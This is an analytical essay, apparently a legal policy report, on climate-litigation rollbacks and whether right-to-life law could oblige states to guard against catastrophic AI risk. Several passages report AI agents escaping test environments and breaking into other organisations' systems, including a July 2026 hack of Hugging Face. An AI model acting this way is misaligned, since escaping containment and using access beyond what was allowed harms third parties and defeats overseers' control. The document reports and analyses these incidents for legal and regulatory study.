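Litigants were already citing talk of a rollback in other lawsuits. An association of refrigeration distributors asked a New York appeals court to suspend a ban on the sale of two refrigerants that warm the climate. According to Barry and Tigre, the association argued, among other things, that a pause would do little harm because the state was considering weaker emissions requirements anyway. The court granted the request in May 2026 in a one-page order, so it is impossible to tell whether this argument influenced the decision.

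### The EPA withdraws the finding behind its rules

In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles threaten public health and welfare. This endangerment finding gave the federal government its legal basis for regulating these gases. The EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, along with the vehicle emissions standards that depended on it.

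The agency mainly argued that it had never had the power to make the finding, because it had misread the 2007 judgment. It also argued that regulating American emissions would not materially affect the global climate. Setzer and Higham observe that the Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in 2007, as Montana's highest court did in *Held*.

The EPA's choice of argument affects how easily later presidents can reverse the repeal. If the agency had said only that the evidence was too weak or the rules too expensive, a future administration could have looked at the evidence again and restored the finding. But if a lawsuit against the repeal leads judges to agree that the Clean Air Act never gave the agency this power, a future administration will need a new law from Congress.

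States, cities, and environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In May 2026 a group of young petitioners asked that court for a stay, which would keep the finding and the vehicle standards in force during the case. They argued that the repeal violates their constitutional rights and a federal law on religious freedom. According to Barry and Tigre, the other challengers took no position on the request.

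In January 2026, the EPA also stopped assigning a monetary value to the lives saved by vehicle emissions rules in its cost-benefit analyses. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents deaths previously valued at $3 billion would now appear to lose money. The legal scholar Richard Revesz calls this a textbook case of arbitrary conduct. A court may agree, but opponents will have to win that argument too before the EPA counts those benefits again.

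### Fewer people able to sue

A legislature can also leave a duty in place and make it harder to enforce. Most of the recent proposals would protect companies. The Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which Republican senators introduced in April 2026, would end pending climate lawsuits against companies and stop states from charging them for the cost of adapting to climate change. New Zealand's government has announced similar protections, and Bavaria has proposed them in Germany. These measures would not block claims against a government, but a parliament could write a law that did.

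Some restrictions on lawsuits have a more sympathetic purpose. Claimants in Ireland have used the 2021 climate law to defeat infrastructure projects that officials had not properly checked against the country's climate goals, and politicians are now discussing limits on such challenges. Those limits might help the country cut emissions by letting wind farms and power lines go ahead with fewer lawsuits, but they could also protect a gas terminal.

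The US government went to court, unsuccessfully, to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing fossil fuel companies, and in May 2026 it sued Minnesota to halt a case already under way. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Suncor v. Boulder*, which could settle the matter for the whole country. The oil companies in that case argue that federal law bars a Colorado city and county from claiming climate damages under state law. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Climate Litigation Updates (March 23, 2026)* notes that the justices also asked whether they have jurisdiction yet. The EPA's repeal may help Boulder, since it is harder to argue that federal regulation leaves no room for state claims when the federal agency says it has no power to regulate.

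Judges may also decide that a dispute does not belong in court. In April 2026 a Wisconsin judge dismissed a case in which 15 young people challenged state laws that limit what the energy regulator can do about pollution and renewable power. The judge expressed sympathy but held that the state constitution leaves energy policy to the legislature.

Organisations that enforce climate duties can also be sued themselves. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay $667 million over protests against an oil pipeline, which a judge later reduced to $345 million. Greenpeace International had sued the pipeline's developers in the Netherlands under European rules against abusive lawsuits, but in May 2026 North Dakota's Supreme Court ordered a lower court to bar Greenpeace International from pursuing much of the Dutch case. The European Court of Human Rights has made associations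 almost indispensable as climate claimants, so the bankruptcy of a large one could leave a duty in force with fewer people able to enforce it.

### New constitutions and new judges

Politicians have easier and less conspicuous ways to weaken a constitutional environmental right than removing it. In October 2024, an amendment to Pakistan's constitution added a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, but it also let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice, a post that had normally gone to the most senior judge. Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who had written the *Leghari* ruling on climate policy, was next in line, but the committee chose a colleague. This shows how a country can strengthen a right on paper while politicians gain influence over the judges who interpret it. It is not evidence of a backlash against climate rulings, because the amendment grew out of a wider conflict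 between politicians and the courts.

Courts also change through ordinary turnover. The Supreme Court decided *Massachusetts v. EPA* 5–4, and none of the five justices in the majority is still on the court. If the dispute over the endangerment finding reaches the current justices, they can narrow the 2007 ruling or overrule it. Germany's constitutional judges serve a single 12-year term, so nearly everyone who decided *Neubauer* will have left by 2033. That ruling was unanimous, so replacing one or two judges should be less likely to undo it.

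### Lawsuits that defend existing rules

Setzer and Higham classify roughly 30 of the 151 climate cases filed in the United States in 2025, or about 20 per cent, as protective. Margaret Barry of Columbia University, using a similar category, put the share at 13 per cent during Donald Trump's first term. Other countries have also had such cases, but fewer.

Many of these lawsuits rely on ordinary administrative law and make no claim about future generations. When the Department of Agriculture removed climate information from its website in early 2025, farming and environmental groups sued, and within about three months the department agreed to restore it. A federal court partly overturned a presidential memorandum that had halted approvals for wind energy, though the government has appealed.

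A dispute over dams on the Columbia River shows why a statute offers more protection than an agreement. The Trump administration withdrew from a 2023 agreement on running the dams while protecting salmon. Oregon and several conservation groups then asked a federal court for an injunction. In February 2026 the judge ordered the government to release more water over the dams because its operating plan probably violated the Endangered Species Act, partly because it failed to account properly for climate change. The government could leave the agreement but still had to obey the Act. The judge refused some of the measures Oregon and the groups wanted, so they recovered only part of what they had lost.

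Brazil had similar cases under Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022. His government left the national Climate Fund largely unused, and four opposition parties sued in 2020. In July 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government had a constitutional duty to run the fund and could not withhold its money. It also treated the Paris Agreement as a human rights treaty, a type of treaty that ranks above ordinary statutes in Brazil. Bolsonaro lost the election that October, and the fund resumed work under his successor, who supported it. The judgment did little to change Bolsonaro's policy while he was in office, but it left the next government with a legal obligation to run the fund.

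More recent Brazilian cases concern the Soy Moratorium, a voluntary agreement from 2006 under which traders refuse soy grown on newly deforested land in the Amazon. The states of Mato Grosso and Rondônia passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that set stricter environmental standards than the law requires. The claimants argue before the Supreme Court that these laws violate the constitution and the principle of non-regression. By 2026, Cargill, Bunge and other large traders had left the agreement while the cases were still pending. Because the agreement is voluntary, the court cannot make them return even if it strikes down the tax laws.

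### When a court can slow or stop a reversal

A court can stop a reversal only if the body carrying it out has broken a rule that it cannot change itself. Agencies must obey statutes, so claimants could win against New York's environment department and the operators of the Columbia River dams. A legislature can repeal its own statute unless a constitution or treaty requires it to keep one. The strongest protection is therefore an existing ruling that the constitution requires a climate law, which the Ontario claimants do not yet have.

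The form of the reversal also matters. If a court strikes down a repeal, the old rule normally comes back into force. When officials fail to issue regulations or spend money, there is no old rule to restore, so the court has to order them to act. Delay then helps the government, as in New York, which can go without its regulations for as long as the stay lasts. A stay of the EPA's repeal, by contrast, would keep the vehicle standards in force during litigation that could take years.

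Even a temporary order can help if it keeps a rule in place until an election. Michael Gerrard, a climate law professor at Columbia, expects the American disputes to depend heavily on the elections of 2026 and 2028. But a court has to act before companies change their plans. A carmaker that has cancelled an electric model may not revive it when a judge restores the emissions standard three years later, especially if the next government could repeal the standard again.

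## Whether the same legal reasoning reaches catastrophic AI risk

As of mid-November 2026, there is no known court ruling or official legal opinion that a state must guard against catastrophic AI risk, and no known lawsuit seeking such a ruling. The nearest case is against companies. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a state court in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want to block the development of new models and accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks.

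The claim relies on a California statute against unfair competition. The groups argue that the companies have violated the state's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The claim does not concern what a government owes its people. An earlier claimant, a resident of Hawaii, also sued a company rather than a government, asking a federal court to stop OpenAI from deploying its products in Hawaii, as he explains in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

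Lawyers have begun to connect the two subjects outside the courtroom. The Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, discussed the Strasbourg climate judgment in a speech about human rights and machines because he considered the problems related (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*). Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go much further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. Silja Vöneky, a German scholar of international law, has also proposed human rights as a basis for governing existential risks.

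The table compares what claimants needed in the climate cases with what they could show about AI.

| What the claimant needs | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficiently real risk | Governments accepted the danger | Governments could dispute it |
| Expert consensus | Agreement on causes, effects and necessary cuts | Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is |
| An agreed minimum standard | Emissions ranges, temperature limits and national targets | General duties, but no figure |
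| The state's own contribution | Every tonne adds to warming | Depends on the developer and on how rivals respond |
| A claimant | Living people, often young, or associations | Living people, though none is singled out |
| A workable order | A target, or a deadline to legislate | Feasible for safety checks, difficult for a limit on capability |

### A reactor and a particle collider

German judges have several times considered a technology that people feared might cause an enormous disaster, and two of the cases are especially relevant to AI. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology.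 A regional court thought parliament should have written more specific rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG).

In *Kalkar Case 1* (8 August 1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It held that parliament had to decide for itself whether to allow nuclear power, but could leave the safety standard open. A standard tied to current science becomes stricter as knowledge improves, while a fixed technical limit goes out of date. The court also accepted some "residual risk". The authorities may license a reactor even if nobody can completely rule out an accident, but the probability must be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it must be. Citizens must accept the risk that remains, an idea that Rybski describes as controversial but consistently applied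 by the court.

The judges said they had no legal criteria for deciding whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, so they left that question to politicians. But they also said that every branch of the state had to try to recognise dangers in time, and that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if circumstances changed. Engineers finished the reactor, but it never generated power, because the state government withheld its approval and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

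The other complaint concerned the Large Hadron Collider, the research organisation CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that it would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for a limit on the collider's energy. On 18 February 2010 three constitutional judges refused to take the case.

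Their order, BVerfG (2010), nevertheless sets a standard that sounds very strict. Paragraph 12, citing *Kalkar*, requires that an apocalyptic outcome of a scientific project be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. Under paragraph 13, the state must take precautions against a catastrophe if scientists are discussing a plausible way it could happen, or at least cannot completely rule one out. If the state itself is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

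The woman lost because she did not give the coherent account of the danger that the court required. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and hardly worked out. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, and most of their colleagues thought the scenarios had been refuted. She argued that the state had to disprove the warnings by experiment. The BVerfG replied that officials would then be unable to tell relevant warnings from hypothetical prophecies, and added in paragraph 26 that the size of the feared disaster does not excuse a claimant from explaining how it might happen. In *Kalkar*, by contrast, everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

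The court said that graver harm lowers the probability at which the state must act, so it needed this requirement to exclude baseless stories about catastrophe. Suppose the threshold fell in exact proportion as the number of possible deaths rose, a formula the court did not adopt. A 1 per cent chance of one death would then count the same as a one in 800 billion chance that all eight billion people die. Someone could claim a higher probability than that for almost any story about the end of the world.

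An American court dismissed a similar lawsuit over the collider. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm" and noted that the US government did not control the collider. Lack of control would be a smaller problem for AI in a country that can regulate the developers.

### What a judge would see about AI

Someone suing over AI would have much better evidence than the woman who feared the collider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats misuse and loss of control as risks that governments should take seriously. AI developers also publish their own assessments of whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

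In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Athrappully reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said that without adequate controls, agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. In a November filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, warned that the risks were much larger than the meltdown of a single nuclear power station (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*).

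The physicists who built the collider said it was safe, whereas some of the people building advanced AI say it might not be. A judge should take these admissions seriously but also ask why the companies made them. Warning investors about a risk makes it harder for them to sue later, and claiming that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good advertising.

The probability estimates for AI are much weaker evidence. According to CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes, which is a personal estimate of something that has never happened. In the Peruvian farmer's case against RWE, court-appointed experts could study the lake, the slope and the house before estimating the chance of a flood. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, and experts who have studied the question for years give very different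 answers.

The incidents help a claimant more, because under paragraph 12 of the collider order, an early sign that a danger is starting to materialise can be enough if many people could suffer serious harm. The July attack shows that agents can break into computers without permission, but not that they could kill large numbers of people or permanently escape human control, which would require several further steps. A claimant would therefore do better to describe a specific danger, such as an attack on hospitals or the power grid, than to ask a court to rule on human extinction.

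Governments could also dispute the evidence more easily than in climate cases. The Dutch state had accepted the climate science before *Urgenda* reached the Supreme Court, and governments endorse the IPCC's conclusions. They have not endorsed the AI safety report's findings in the same way, and the report does not recommend specific policies. A company's admission does not bind the state.

In Germany, a complaint about AI would probably succeed in showing a danger, which the collider complaint failed to do, but then lose. The court would ask whether the state had taken no precautions or completely inadequate ones, the lenient test that the government passed in *Neubauer*. The BVerfG also leaves disputed scientific questions to a government that has collected the evidence and assessed the risk responsibly. A government with an AI law and a body that tests models would be difficult to beat.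 The complaint would be much stronger if the government had never assessed the risk. The strict sentences in the 2010 order are of limited use as a precedent, because three judges wrote them while turning down a complaint, and the outcome did not depend on them.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Druzin and colleagues try to overcome the uncertainty with the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has become part of general international law, that it now applies to health and technology as well as the environment, and that courts have built it into the right to life.

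The first two steps are contested. The Rio Declaration refers to environmental degradation. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges said that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, endorsed a precautionary approach in 2019, but in a passage about the environment and climate change. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge much of this disagreement. Their conclusion about AI is a reasonable proposal for extending the law, but it is hard to call it settled law.

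The committee's case law also supports them less than they suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered dangers that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. The case supports their point that the committee will consider threats that are not imminent. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same argument about AI, and claimants would then have to show that there was less time to act.

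The precautionary principle also leaves open how much precaution is enough. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of it as potentially paralysing, since both acting and failing to act can cause harm. However, he supports precaution against a possible catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability, a description that fits AI better than most technologies. He would still choose the cheapest measures that reduce the risk.

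### Dangers created by private companies

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies develop most of the leading AI models. Climate claimants faced a similar difficulty, because companies and households produce most emissions. They overcame it by arguing that the state had failed to regulate those emitters.

The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty in cases about more immediate dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a mudslide struck the town of Tyrnauz after officials had failed to repair a dam or set up warning posts. In both cases the court found a violation of the right to life, which requires states to regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, set up, operated,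 secured and supervised, and to make those in charge take practical steps to protect people.

Each part of that duty has an obvious counterpart for AI. A state could require a licence before a company trains a very powerful model, set security standards to prevent theft, and send inspectors. But these two cases don't establish that the duty covers AI, because the Turkish and Russian authorities knew what the danger was and had been told how to reduce it. Neither government could plausibly say that experts disagreed about the danger, as a government could about catastrophic AI risk.

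Other Strasbourg rulings are less helpful to claimants. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court required a "real and immediate risk" to a person's life. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), it rejected a claim by people living near a nuclear power station because they had not shown that renewing the station's licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Claimants can respond by citing *Urgenda*, where the Dutch judges read "immediate" to mean that the danger directly threatens people, even if it lies years ahead. But in that case everyone accepted what was causing the harm.

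In *Urgenda* no country could excuse itself by saying that its emissions were small, because each tonne adds to warming, but the effect of stopping one AI developer depends on what the others do. To use invented figures, suppose that three companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a combined chance of about 3 per cent. Closing one lowers the total to about 2 per cent, but if a less careful rival with a 2 per cent chance takes its place, the total rises to about 4 per cent. A government could make the same argument without figures, and it would be harder to dismiss than the Dutch waterbed argument. The argument works best against an outright ban. A rule requiring a company to secure its models against theft would reduce the danger from that company without necessarily driving it out of the market.

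### Why American claimants sue the companies

In the United States, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* is an obstacle for anyone suing to make the government regulate AI. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him and caused permanent brain damage. County social workers in Wisconsin had received reports of abuse for two years but left him at home. In 1989 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated his constitutional rights. The Constitution forbids the state to take a person's life or liberty without due process, but it does not generally require the state to protect people from one another.

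If officials had no constitutional duty to protect a particular child they knew was in danger, it is hard to argue that the federal government must protect 340 million people from a danger that experts still dispute. There are two main exceptions: the state must protect people it holds in custody, and many federal appeals courts allow claims when officials created the danger or made it worse. A claimant might use the second exception if the government had deployed a dangerous system or forced a developer to remove its safeguards, but failing to pass an AI law would not be enough.

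International human rights law offers little help in American courts. The United States has joined the UN treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life, but declared that people cannot sue under it directly in US courts. It also has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee.

It therefore makes sense to sue the companies, since private defendants can owe duties that the government does not. According to Athrappully, a developer in California also cannot escape liability by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But claimants still have to persuade a judge to act before the harm happens. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people and prefer to stop conduct that resembles something that has already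 killed them. After an attack like the one in July, a court has a past event to compare the conduct with.

### No carbon budget for AI

Dutch judges could order a specific cut in emissions because governments had endorsed the same range of cuts for years. No government has agreed to a number for acceptable AI risk, and it is unclear what the number would measure.

Computing power is the most obvious candidate for an AI equivalent of the carbon budget. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer. Regulators can estimate this quantity in advance, as they can with emissions. But warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide, whereas nobody knows how the danger of a model changes when its developer doubles the computing power. Developers also keep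 finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The EU uses its threshold to decide when a company must take extra care, without claiming that disaster becomes likely at that point.

A probability limit would be no easier to enforce. If a court allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, the government would have to prove that the risk was within that limit, but the methods for measuring AI risk cannot distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand.

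International agreements are also too general. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in 2024, requires that activities throughout the life of an AI system be consistent with human rights. A judge could use this to show that states recognise the problem, but could not derive a specific safety test from it. Druzin and colleagues say there is not yet a basic legal framework for dealing with the threat, and hope that establishing a duty to regulate would provide one. They deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take, so a government could accept the duty and still pass a weak law.

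The procedural parts of the climate rulings may be the better comparison. The Strasbourg court expected Switzerland to quantify its emissions, adopt targets and keep them up to date, but did not set the country's carbon budget. A court could similarly ask whether the state has assessed the danger from advanced AI, given someone the power to inspect developers, and reviewed its rules after serious incidents. A judge could check whether the government has tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without knowing that probability. This list of questions is an extrapolation from the climate and hazardous-activity cases, and no court has adopted it for AI.

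Claimants would have an even easier task if parliament had already passed a safety law and the government was ignoring it. They could then rely on the statute, as the French climate claimants did with the national emissions target, without having to prove that the right to life required the safety measures.

### Who could sue, and what they could ask for

Lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk could almost completely avoid the questions of whether future people hold rights and whether anyone may speak for them. If a disaster could happen within the next few decades, it threatens people who can already go to court, including old people. Human extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, but a judge would not need to decide whether that wrongs anybody.

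It is hard for an individual to show that a danger to everyone affects them in particular. The Strasbourg court rejected the individual Swiss women's claims because their exposure to heat was not intense enough. Someone who says that AI might kill the entire population would have even more trouble meeting that test. The court let associations sue instead, but it created that rule specifically for climate change and could decline to extend it to AI.

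German law may be more open on this point. In the collider case, the constitutional judges did not object that the woman shared the danger with everyone else on Earth. They also accepted that she need not finish an ordinary trial first, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before the trial ended, and the destruction she predicted would permanently end her rights. The same reasoning would help a claimant seeking an urgent order about AI.

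The claimant would still need to ask for something a judge could supervise. The non-profit groups in San Francisco want an immediate injunction against any system more capable than each company's best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also ban work on programs that continuously improve themselves without human oversight.

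It would be easy to tell whether a company had obeyed an order to stop all training, but harder to tell whether a new model is "more capable". A new model might write better software than the last one but know less about biology, and a company could make an existing model more useful by connecting it to new tools without retraining it. The court would need experts to choose the tests and inspectors to find out what companies were doing internally. American judges refused to take on this kind of supervision in *Juliana*, though the defendant there was the national government and the order would have covered an entire energy system.

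A case against a government would have a better chance if it sought a narrower order. A judge could require a minister to publish a risk assessment by a certain date, or tell parliament to close a gap in a licensing law, and anyone could check whether that had happened. In Germany, *Kalkar* would support such an order indirectly, because it requires the state to look for dangers in time. But a government can publish a superficial assessment, just as it can adopt an optimistic emissions forecast, and the claimant would then have to return to court to dispute the assessment's quality.

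### Losing control as a loss of freedom

The intertemporal freedom argument that won in *Neubauer* seems at first to suit AI particularly well. People could no longer change their laws or reverse earlier decisions if they permanently lost control of very powerful AI systems. A 20-year-old could argue that permissive rules today endanger the freedom she should have at 50. No court has considered applying the argument to AI, so this is an extrapolation.

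The simplest form of the argument does not fit the German reasoning, because the judges objected to restrictions that the state itself would later have to impose. If an AI system took control, the system or the company that built it would be restricting people's freedom. A German court would probably treat that as the state's failure to protect people and apply its lenient test. Article 20a would not help much either, since it protects animals and the natural foundations of life and does not mention human control over technology.

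The parallel with *Neubauer* would be closer if the state allowed companies to build and release dangerous systems for ten years and then had to act in an emergency to protect people's lives. It might have to shut down data centres, monitor private computers or ban programs that hospitals and firms had come to depend on. As in *Neubauer*, the state itself would be restricting people's freedom, and its delay would have made the restrictions far harsher than if it had acted earlier.

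A version of this argument came up in *Kalkar*, where the regional court feared that widespread use of breeder reactors would endanger individual freedom. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court answered in 1978 that nobody could yet foresee whether this would happen, that the reactor was only a prototype, and that suitable ways to counter such dangers might exist later. It added that parliament would have to act if the danger became more likely.

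The climate complainants did better 43 years later because a carbon budget let them calculate roughly when the restrictions would come. For AI, nobody can say whether restrictions will be necessary, which ones, or when. A court would therefore be more likely to follow *Kalkar* and tell parliament to keep monitoring the risk. The climate argument would be stronger if the state adopted a binding safety limit and then let developers approach it without a plan for what to do once they reached it.

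### Diluted rights and blocked technology

Some critics do not want courts to take this step even if the law allows it. One reader of *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022), an internet forum post, worried that making everything a human rights issue would make it harder to concentrate on the most important ones. Lawyers sometimes call this rights inflation.

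The objection is stronger against a new right to be safe from AI than against the existing right to life. Turkey violated the right to life by failing to deal with methane at a rubbish tip, and a death caused by an AI system would be no less serious. Ramiro makes a similar point about nuclear weapons and suggests that the real difference may be probability. That seems right, which is why it matters so much that courts require a coherent account of the danger. Without that requirement, they would have to treat a well-supported warning about biological weapons the same way as the fear that a collider would destroy the planet.

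Another participant imagined a British judge delaying a new computer-chip factory by five years because the planners had not considered whether its chips might contribute to human extinction. Ramiro thought judges were neither powerful nor daring enough to block technology in general, but conceded that abuse was a risk. The BVerfG raised the same concern in paragraph 25 of its 2010 decision, warning that if claimants could rely on untestable predictions of disaster, they could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

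John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that strong precaution gives too little weight to the benefits of innovation. The right to life can also support his position. Druzin and colleagues point out that UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life, for instance against disease outbreaks. A court that froze development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a treatment, and the patients who needed it would probably not be represented in the case. An order requiring the government to investigate the danger and supervise developers carries much less risk of such a delay.

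## Whether a court-made AI duty would last and arrive in time

If a court recognised a duty to guard against catastrophic AI risk, the value of that duty would depend on what the judges ordered and whether the order still made sense years later. An invented case makes the possible orders easier to compare.

### A hypothetical case against a European state

In this hypothetical case, an association sues an EU member state in January 2027. It argues that the state is breaching the right to life because it has no adequate system for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. The state has an AI strategy and a small team that reads the companies' safety reports. But nobody in government can insist on testing a model, and the state has no plan for an attack by AI agents on hospitals or the power grid. The association wins, and the judges consider two possible orders.

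One order would set a fixed technical threshold. A public body would have to approve any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations before anyone could offer it in the country.

The other order would require a process. Within a year, the state would have to publish an assessment of the danger and give a public body the legal power to test models and demand incident reports. It would then have to monitor the risk and revise its rules every year and after any serious incident. Ministers who rejected the body's advice would have to publish their reasons.

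The fixed threshold would become less effective as training became more efficient. Suppose that training a model able to plan a serious attack on a power grid now takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that developers halve the computation required each year. After two years, training such a model would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations and would no longer require approval. Under the second order, the state would have to assess what models could do at each review, so the rules would still cover a dangerous model that took less computation to train.

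How well either order worked would also depend on who was in power.

| Government | Fixed threshold | Duty to assess, regulate, monitor and revise |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | Passes the law, then adds rules of its own as the number ages | Uses the order to obtain money and staff, and keeps the rules current |
| Indifferent | Passes the law and forgets about it | Publishes a thin assessment and gives the testing body few staff |
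| Campaigning on repeal | Repeals the law and says, perhaps correctly, that the number is out of date | Keeps the body but cuts its budget and appoints a head who sees no danger |

A willing government would probably have done much of this anyway. The order would mainly help its AI minister win arguments with the finance ministry, and leave a working system for the next government.

The indifferent government could evade the second order more easily, because a superficial assessment would be harder to expose than a failure to pass a law containing the threshold. But a government that obeyed the first order exactly would eventually protect people from very little.

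Judges could make the second order harder to evade by specifying things outsiders can check, such as a deadline, the testing body's powers and the publication of its results. They could also require the state to set its own threshold and update it every year, much as the Strasbourg court left Switzerland to choose its own emissions targets. This looks like the best design, since a missing threshold would be obvious and the state could update an old threshold without a new judgment.

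If the court's threshold became outdated, a government elected to repeal the rules could ask the court to lift the order because circumstances had changed. The judges would then have to decide whether the technology had made the threshold pointless. The government could not use that argument to abandon a duty to revise the rules. If that duty rested on the ECHR or the constitution and the government openly abolished the testing body, the association would also have a clear decision to challenge.

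Cutting the body's budget would be safer for ministers. Each cut might be lawful, but after a few years the body might be unable to test anything. Ministers would still have to explain in public, under the order, why they saw no danger, and the association could compare their explanation with the body's test results for as long as the body produced them.

### What the EU already regulates

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

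The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

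Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission did not have complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies. But in November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that requests for information come first and investigations are possible, which suggests the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

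The hypothetical state would argue that it had left the subject to the EU, which is a serious defence. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a national court could not order a minister to enforce them. According to its preamble, the Act also prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to. A national ban on unapproved models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would probably conflict with that. The national judges might have to consult the European Court of Justice before ruling, which could easily add a year.

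The defence is weaker against the second order. The Act does not cover preparing a country's hospitals for an attack or writing its emergency plans. A national government can also assess the danger without restricting what anyone sells. But the judges would have to be careful about the testing body's powers, because requiring developers to hand over their models might overlap with the Commission's work.

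The Act may also have a large gap. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lawyers say that its research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, and this summer's break-ins happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate a model once it is on sale but has little power over what the model does in the developer's laboratory before then. A national court could not close this gap, but it could require the government to acknowledge the gap in its assessment and explain what it was doing about it in Brussels.

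The EU rules that people can most easily enforce in court are much simpler. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can enforce the ban directly in court. A judge can see whether an app produces such images, but would find it much harder to decide whether a developer had adequately reduced the risk that its model might help someone attack a power grid.

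The AI Act is much harder to repeal than a national law, because a member state whose new government dislikes it cannot do so alone. Repeal requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and enough other member states' governments.

### A treaty with one ratification

The association could also cite the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but it is not yet known to be in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the EU in May.

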